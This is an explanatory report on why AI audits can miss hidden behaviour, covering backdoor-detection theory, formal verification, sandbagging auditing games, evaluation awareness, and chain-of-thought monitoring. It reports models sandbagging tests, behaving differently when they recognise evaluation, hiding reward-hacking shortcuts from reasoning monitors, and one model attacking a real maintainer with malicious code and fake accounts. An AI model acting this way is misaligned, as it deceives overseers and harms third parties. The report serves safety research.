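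The random trigger gives the defender a chance. Consider a class of functions that each return yes for exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the original could return yes for the trigger and the altered function could return yes for some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always receive a function with one randomly placed yes, together with a random input for which it returns no, so the defender could not tell the two cases apart.

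With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence, meaning the probability of winning against the strongest attacker, is 1 − Θ(VC·ε) or one half, whichever is larger. Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the rules "recommend every machine that costs more than some amount" have a VC dimension of 1. They can produce either answer on a single machine, but given two machines, no such rule recommends the cheaper one and rejects the more expensive one. Rules that recommend everything between two prices have a VC dimension of 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two machines but can't produce "yes, no, yes" on three machines in order of price.

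Christiano and colleagues also give explicit constants. For a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, with one half as the floor in each case. With ε = 0.0001, this gives:

| VC dimension | Some defender achieves at least | No defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 100 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50% | about 50% |

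The defence works by relearning the function. With ε = 0.0001, the defender draws about 2,000 random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. A learning algorithm then uses those records to predict the answer for the input being checked. There is at most a 20% chance that the attacker changed the answer on one or more of the 2,000 inputs, so the records usually match the original function. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

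If the class is very flexible, 2,000 records are little help in predicting the answer to the next input. If the class can produce every pattern of answers on 10,000 inputs, flipping one answer gives another ordinary member of the class, and the defender has no reason to think that anyone altered it.

A smaller ε helps the defender in this game, although it makes random testing harder because the tester has to find the trigger. The defender only has to judge whether a given input is the trigger, and an attacker who may change very few answers has to choose a function that looks unusual for its class. But the guarantee is of little use for very flexible classes. With a VC dimension of one billion, it would be better than chance only for ε below about one in 30 billion.

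### Defenders with limited computing power

The learning algorithm in this defence takes exponential time, so it quickly becomes unusable as inputs get longer. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a practical algorithm.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. If ε is small enough, the same majority vote with this faster learning algorithm is a polynomial-time defence for every such class. However, in at least one standard theoretical model of computation, some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

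Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can detect backdoors in general polynomial-size Boolean circuits noticeably better than chance, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no practical defence can work for every network.

Decision trees can be defended with very little computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of the path, called a leaf. The defender follows the input to its leaf, counts the questions on the way and rejects the input if there were too many. This works because an answer that applies to very few inputs must come at the end of a long path. If a tree has up to 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely and the attacker may change at most one answer in ten billion, a defender who rejects any input that passes through 17 or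 more different questions wins at least 99% of the time.

This defence never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the function reached its answer, and they would like to find similar defences for other classes of functions. For logical formulas, looking for a gate (one of the formula's basic steps) that receives an unusual combination of signals does not always work. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives every combination fairly often on random inputs, so a defender would first have to rewrite the formula in another form. No one yet knows whether shallow circuits, which are less powerful than general ones, have an efficient defence.

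### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to remove one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The analogy comes from Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 impossibility result.

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, and somebody has tampered with its answer to 30 + 45. To find that sum, a user can pick a random number, say 62, and ask the program for 30 + 62, which is 92, and for 45 − 62, which is 83 modulo 100. The user then asks for 92 + 83 and gets the correct answer, 75, without asking for 30 + 45. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of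 questions, the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to trained models. In their example, a tax office buys a model that flags fraudulent tax returns, and the supplier has secretly rigged it to clear certain people. To judge a return, the office would combine the model's outputs on random returns, where a model with good overall accuracy is usually right. This works even if the attacker chooses which return to corrupt, because the office never relies on the model's output for that return.

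Correcting a model's answer to one question by using its answers to random others requires a known mathematical relation between the true answers. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for cases where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They can also clean a whole model if the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a type that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input variables. These are assumptions about the world, such as how income relates to fraud, and the owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. But no such method can work for every possible distribution of data.

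The cleaned model is also guaranteed to be accurate only on average, so it can still be wrong about a particular tax return. Its answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

A better-known technique, randomized smoothing, queries the model on slightly changed copies of the input and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by also corrupting the answers to all the nearby inputs, which barely reduces overall accuracy. Their methods avoid this by spreading the queries over the whole distribution.

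The appliance shop couldn't use these methods as they stand, because nobody has shown how to reconstruct advice about one washing machine from a language model's answers to other, random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

### Rice's theorem and the cost of checking every input

Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that verifying an AI system is impossible in principle. They usually appeal to Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs a password". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to argue that nobody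 can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can keep certifying a truly general AI as safe.

The theorem does not apply to the question an auditor usually faces. It covers all programs, including those that never stop, and inputs of any length. The auditor has a single model with fixed weights, a maximum input length and a fixed amount of computation for each token. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so the question is decidable. With unlimited time, the auditor could run them all, calculate the exact probability of every output and check whether any input triggers the behaviour.

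Checking every possible input would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

Both papers accept the distinction. Melo and colleagues propose designing AI systems that always stop after a finite number of steps, so the theorem would not apply to them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too much computation. His stronger conclusion concerns systems that rewrite themselves, where a safety certificate may no longer hold after a rewrite. A developer who updates a model every month faces a milder form of this problem, because each update needs a new proof. An assistant with unlimited external memory and running time would also be closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers, but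 real products have limits on both.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, show exactly where the boundary of what is provable lies for one type of network, the transformer encoder. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models, and an encoder is a version that reads a text and classifies it. Sälzer and colleagues ask whether any input makes the network give a chosen output, which is also what an auditor asks when looking for a trigger.

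- If inputs can have any length and the network's numbers can have unlimited precision, the question is undecidable.
- If inputs have a maximum length, it is decidable. It is NP-complete when the running time counts relative to the length limit itself. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed trigger, but no known algorithm can always find one, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.
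- If the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, the question is decidable even for inputs of any length. But in the worst case it provably takes more than polynomial time.

Comparing a suspect model with a reference model believed to be clean can be harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for a simplified kind of transformer, deciding whether two models always give the same output is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially. Even simple properties of basic neural networks are hard to verify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete.

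The difference between a question that is undecidable and one that takes too long to compute matters in practice. If the question were undecidable, no algorithm could answer it for every model, however fast computers became. Tools may still work on particular networks and properties despite a long worst-case running time.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a specified region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Many tools do this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y must lie between −1 and 2. The tool calculates these ranges layer by layer through the network. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the property holds throughout the region. If it does contain one, the calculated range may be wider than the true range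 of outputs, so the tool divides the region into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take a very long time.

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
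| Estimator of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | For inputs in given ranges, the estimate stays within an expected range |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of a small image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
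| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | The vehicle in the image appears at roughly the requested distance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 values |

Research groups and companies proposed these problems as challenges, and a tool scores nothing for a problem it can't settle within the time limit. The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The road-image generator has up to 68 million parameters but takes only five numbers as input, so the region to search has five dimensions.

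Transformers are much harder to verify. The designers of the vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers to make them manageable, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than these models. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* describes verifying transformers as still largely out of reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list scalability and speed as the main points of comparison between tools.

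The scoring rules reflect how much harder it is to check that no violation exists than to check that one does. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers can run the network on that input to check. They have no similarly simple way to check a report that no violation exists. When tools disagree, the organisers accept the violation if the input causes it, and otherwise they accept that the property holds. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

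One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling inputs and refining the most promising ones. Its developer describes its reports of "no violation" as high-confidence but unsound, so they do not prove that no violation exists.

Even a tool fast enough for large language models would need a precise statement of what to prove. "The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255" translates directly into inequalities between numbers, but "The assistant never gives biased advice about a manufacturer" does not. The shop would have to suspect Marlock already to write a rule about it. A proof also covers only the inputs specified in its statement. If an image classifier provably keeps its label under tiny changes to one photograph, no trigger made of such changes can alter that photograph's label. A sticker in the corner could still be a trigger, and so could tiny changes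 to a different photograph.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Many of the impossibility proofs rely on an adversary who designs a model to defeat inspection, so they arguably have little bearing on flaws that arise by accident. The theorists partly agree. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the backdoored circuits in their negative result.

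If the Marlock bias came from old promotional transcripts, it supports the objection, because nobody tried to hide it and an adaptive tester would probably find it. The developer could also search the fine-tuning data for brands that get unusual praise. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model learns bad behaviour in training, access to the whole training process, including the data, might reveal a trigger that is hard to find in the finished model.

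But the objection does not apply to the passive bound, which needs no attacker and no cryptography. The bound needs only a condition that is rare in the tests and common in use, and behaviour that looks normal the rest of the time. Snow can be such a condition without anyone planning it. If an accidental flaw also shows up faintly on other inputs, the tester may do better than the bound suggests, but nobody can assume this about a flaw they haven't found.

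Some of the reassuring theorems also don't cover accidental flaws. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to act differently otherwise. Their defence assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, which may not hold for deceptive alignment, where the trigger arises from the training data and the model's architecture. The defence also relearns the function from examples, and if a similar learning process produced the flaw, the relearned copies might have it too. The researchers see more promise in mechanistic defences, although ordinary trained networks are hard to reverse-engineer even when nobody has obscured them.

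The weight this objection deserves depends on whom the auditor has to trust. A bank that buys a model from an unknown supplier can't dismiss the cryptographic results, because the supplier may have both the skill and the motive to hide something. A developer checking a model that its own staff trained on data they know has less reason to worry about those results. But this doesn't show how well the developer's tests detect accidental flaws, which someone still has to measure.

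## Models that behave differently when tested

When tests find no unwanted behaviour, the behaviour may be absent, the tests may have missed its trigger, or the model may have recognised the tests and behaved better than it does in ordinary use. The results look the same in each case. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of research and found "no confirmed instances". That phrase describes what the testers saw, and it is consistent with all three explanations.

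Asking more questions helps if the tests have missed the trigger by chance. If the appliance shop's tester hasn't mentioned Marlock, 30,000 typical questions will probably reveal the bias. But if the assistant favours Marlock only when a customer has an order history, and the tester uses new accounts, the tester will see fair answers however many questions they ask. The same happens whenever a behaviour depends on something that always differs between tests and real use.

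### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The term does not imply consciousness. Test environments often have features that ordinary use lacks, such as invented companies and simulated websites, and a model's behaviour can depend on these as on any other part of the input.

Evaluators measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its chain of thought for remarks about testing, or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. The two measures can differ widely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking challenges to see whether it would stay within the rules. The model mentioned the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, 45% of its answers identified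 the real purpose. The question may have prompted some of those answers, and neither figure measures how often recognising the test changed what the model did.

Recognition matters because it breaks an assumption behind the rule of three, that the test samples resemble ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and recognises a fraction r of them. Only n(1 − r) runs then sample its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit rises from about 3/n to

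3 / [n(1 − r)]

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of hidden behaviour is 1% if the model recognises none of them as tests and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises them all, the runs set no limit and the test's sensitivity is zero. The evaluator rarely knows what share of the runs the model recognises.

A model that behaves differently when tested is an extreme case of Srivastava's theorem about conditions that are rare in testing and common in use. The condition is that nobody is testing the model, so its rate in tests, ε, is zero. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ therefore stays at 1, and the minimum error never falls, however many inputs, m, the tester tries.

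A test could also overestimate misbehaviour in real use. A model might misbehave more when it treats its surroundings as simulated, since no real person would be affected in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call treating the surroundings as simulated "simulation awareness", and measure it separately for this reason. They still advise evaluators to take such misbehaviour seriously, because models sometimes treat real surroundings as simulated. They cite OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

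### Sandbagging

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which hides its usual inclinations. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, which hides its capabilities. Developers often use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could reach users with too few.

A model might underperform on tests to pursue a goal of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also mention more mundane causes. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or an honest one could cause this by accident, for example if training a model to stop openly refusing requests leads it to give poor answers without saying so.

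### The December 2025 auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an auditing game to test whether evaluators could spot sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, which proved that it had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, though the red team had trained odd but harmless habits into two of them.

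A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which of five tests: general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, tic-tac-toe, and hacking challenges in which the model searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. The blue team didn't know the passwords or how the red team had trained the models. They could compare each model with a smaller reference model that they knew to be sound, but they weren't allowed to compare the models under test with one another. They had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training the models, then another 80 for a second phase in which training was allowed. They didn't learn their score between the phases.

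The blue team judged a model correctly if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a model that was sandbagging, or at 50% or less for one that was not.

| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking challenges; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
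| Baobab | Sound; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound; sometimes switched language in mid-reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model in five correctly without training access (Oak) and two in five with it (Cedar and Maple). In the first phase, they passed only Cedar, which was a sandbagger, and reported that they were confident it was the only model fit to deploy. They flagged the other sandbagger and all three sound models, so passing their audit was, if anything, a reason for suspicion. However, five models are too few to estimate a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate, and Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded high ones.

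### Transcripts, prompts and probes

The blue team read transcripts of the tests and had AI agents compare them with the reference model's. They found nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. One reasoning question was to count the musical instruments in a list of belongings. The correct answer is 11, which includes five trombones. Cedar answered 11 with its password and 8 without it, and the reference model answered 6. A reader who sees only the 8 cannot tell that Cedar could have done better.

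Some of the sound models looked more suspicious. An agent took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that it had aimed for an unremarkable result. The blue team also suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was the reference model, which the blue team knew to be sound, with extra layers that only made it look larger. It behaved just like the reference model, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging.

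The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It gave each model worked examples and sixteen system prompts, looking for a jump in score that would reveal hidden ability. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model, and even prompts unrelated to the tasks, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of sound models. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a misleading baseline. Prompting succeeded once, when Oak gained 8 percentage points on the hacking challenges and the blue team estimated a 75% probability that it was sandbagging there. The team also tried to get the models to incriminate themselves, but analysis after the game showed that the sandbaggers did so no more often than the sound models.

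Probes were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team hardly used the results. The team trained linear probes to separate activations on honest statements from those on dishonest ones, then ran the probes during the tests. Cedar had high deception scores across many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also responded to double negatives, which both Baobab and Oak overused, and the blue team had no clean way to subtract that effect. Maple looked deceptive as well, because the blue team had calibrated Maple's scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, Maple would not have looked deceptive.

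The blue team checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and looking for a rise in its deception score. Oak's probe failed this check, so they rightly ignored it. Cedar's reading was correct, but after so many problems they didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

An earlier trial game suggests how much the odd habits mattered. It used simpler models, and none of the sound ones had such habits. In 40 person-hours, without probes or training, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

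### What one correct demonstration did

For the second phase, the blue team chose a transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. They fine-tuned the suspect model on that one transcript many times, kept the version that gained the most, and measured its score on the whole test. One worked answer to a chemistry question contains very little information about how to answer the others, so if the score rises sharply, the model probably already had the ability.

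This worked on Cedar. After training on one demonstration from a test, Cedar always scored higher on that test than it did with its password. The gains were larger on the tests where it had been hiding more of its ability. The blue team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%.

The blue team ran out of time before trying the training method on the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak sandbagged. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. Giving Oak its password raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was a poor measure of how much ability Oak had been hiding.

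Models that were not sandbagging also improved. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team continued to believe that it was sandbagging. The reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Most models scored almost perfectly at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

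The method was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is. The score after training is a better guide to what the model can do, whether sandbagging or poor prompting lowered the first score. Taylor and colleagues recommend using the method this way in the short term.

Because Cedar sandbagged broadly, training it on demonstrations from one test usually raised its scores on others too. This did not help against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse had no effect on either sandbagger. An evaluator therefore needs a correct solution to the kind of task on which the model is hiding its ability, which may be hard to get for the most dangerous tasks.

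### Limits of the game

The main limitation is that the red team directly trained the models to underperform. Cedar and Oak did so by default, rather than recognising a test and then deciding to do badly. They wrote down no plan to underperform, so the blue team couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made them harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident. The setup is a fair model of a dishonest developer, who could train a model in the same way.

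The one-demonstration result may be too optimistic for the same reason. Training may recover hidden ability more easily from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal, since the second kind might adapt to resist the training. Both sandbagging models also came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and every test had clear right answers. Open-ended work, such as planning a research project, would give an evaluator less to check.

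The game also dealt only with ability. An evaluator can find out whether a model can solve a problem by training it towards the correct answer. This method doesn't show whether a model would break the rules when it isn't being tested, because training on examples of good or bad conduct changes the inclination the evaluator wants to measure.

### Fewer attacks and more recognition of tests

UK AISI faced this difficulty after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it was measuring models' hacking skills under conditions that its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt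 caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

To see how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else instead. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some stopped short.

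| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
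| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). The possibility of an alignment test came up far more often in the newer Claude models' reasoning, and those models were much more likely to identify the test's purpose when asked. For Opus 5.5, 300 runs without the unwanted behaviour would put the upper limit on its rate at about 1%, if recognising the test made no difference to how the model behaved and repeated runs of a scenario count as independent. The limit would be higher the more the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

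GPT-5.5 had the same perfect record as Opus 5.5, but when it stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as steps it couldn't carry out, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low as well, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its maximum context length before the test ended. The figure for GPT-6 Astra could instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real challenge.

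Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident in simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped to ask it about the situation. With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When left to carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

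A tester who relied on direct questioning would have found no problem with a model that attacked every time. This gap wasn't limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three still showed a clear gap.

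The six included Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had almost clean records in the 100 challenges. The comparison isn't exact, since the replay began with an attack already under way and counted preparations as well as attempts. But it shows that a rate near zero in one set of scenarios may reveal little about the rate in another. Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

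Opus 5.5 was the exception and attacked in neither test. Järviniemi and colleagues read its transcripts and think it may have improved on earlier Claude models partly because it reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment. That reasoning generally led models not to attack.

### Fewer admissions and more shortcuts

During training, models sometimes get a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a measure of this problem improved while the problem grew. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

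The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

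A developer who tracked only the written reasoning would have seen a steep improvement. A monitor that read only the reasoning, caught every shortcut mentioned there and never raised a false alarm would have had a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If a solution had a 10% prior probability of containing a shortcut, a clean reading from this monitor would have lowered that probability to 1.2% at the start and 3.9% at the end.

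This was a small run and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon takes silent shortcuts at these rates. But it gives fairly good evidence about the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

The result also agrees with OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Developers can also apply such pressure by mistake, as Google did.

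### How much the visible reasoning reveals

Evaluation awareness and hidden shortcuts may be manageable for now, because present models mostly write such things down. An evaluator can read the reasoning, see which runs the model treated as tests, and discount them. OpenAI found that models commonly stated their intent very clearly, sometimes with the words "Let's hack", and that a second model reading the reasoning could flag the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues consider access to the reasoning crucial to understanding the July incident. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

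Concealment may also make a model less capable, in which case the most dangerous work would be the hardest to hide. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, that the model can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

The opposing evidence mostly concerns what models leave out of their reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an earlier UK AISI study of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought. When the institute asked about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. In the replays of the July incident, the share of attacking runs in which a model reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems ranged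 from 11% to 57%. A monitor that relied only on such reasoning would have missed many of the attacks, though one that also checked the model's actions might have caught them.

A model's visible reasoning can still mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by asserting, on bad grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, according to which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

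The objection also depends on models continuing to write their reasoning down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Developers can also be slow to notice such an ability. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it had unusually strong control over its chain of thought, because the benchmark for measuring this didn't exist yet.

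The objection therefore holds much better for what the reasoning contains than for what it omits. When a model writes that it is probably in a test, the evaluator has good reason to discount that run, but the model may have recognised other runs as tests without mentioning it. Suppose a model had 300 clean runs and the recognition rates measured for Mythos 5. Discounting the 2% of runs in which the reasoning raised the possibility of a test would leave 294 runs and an upper limit of about 1%. If the 45% from later questioning is closer to the truth, only 165 runs sampled ordinary behaviour, and the limit is about 1.8%. If a model recognises nearly every test and rarely mentions it, discounting only the runs that mention it would give a limit that is far too low.

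## What it means when an internal scan finds nothing

A language model's written reasoning can omit relevant information, so inspectors also examine its internal computation. The model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its own result to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most internal tools read it. When such a tool finds nothing, that result covers only the numbers it read and the patterns it can detect.

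### Tools that read activations

To build a linear probe for dishonesty, a researcher runs statements labelled honest or dishonest through the model and records the activations at one layer. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for honest statements from the average for dishonest ones, which gives a direction. The probe scores a new input by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Suppose the layer had only two activations. If dishonest statements average (3, 1) and honest ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0), and an input with activations (4, 7) scores 8. The 7 is multiplied by zero, so this probe misses anything that the model represents only in the second activation.

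A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of nearly all zeros and then rebuilds the original from it. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero entries. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature, and a researcher works out what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used autoencoders with about 16,000 to 131,000 features, so nobody is likely to check them all by hand.

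A model turns the activations of its last layer into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of the model's prediction at that point. It might show "Marlock" ranking high in a middle layer of the appliance shop's assistant, but it could easily miss a tendency to leave out a machine's faults, because that tendency doesn't correspond to any one token.

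An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An inspector gives it activations from the suspect model and asks, for example, whether the model is hiding something, and the oracle answers in ordinary language. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the right answer, so it may be wrong about kinds of content that the training didn't include.

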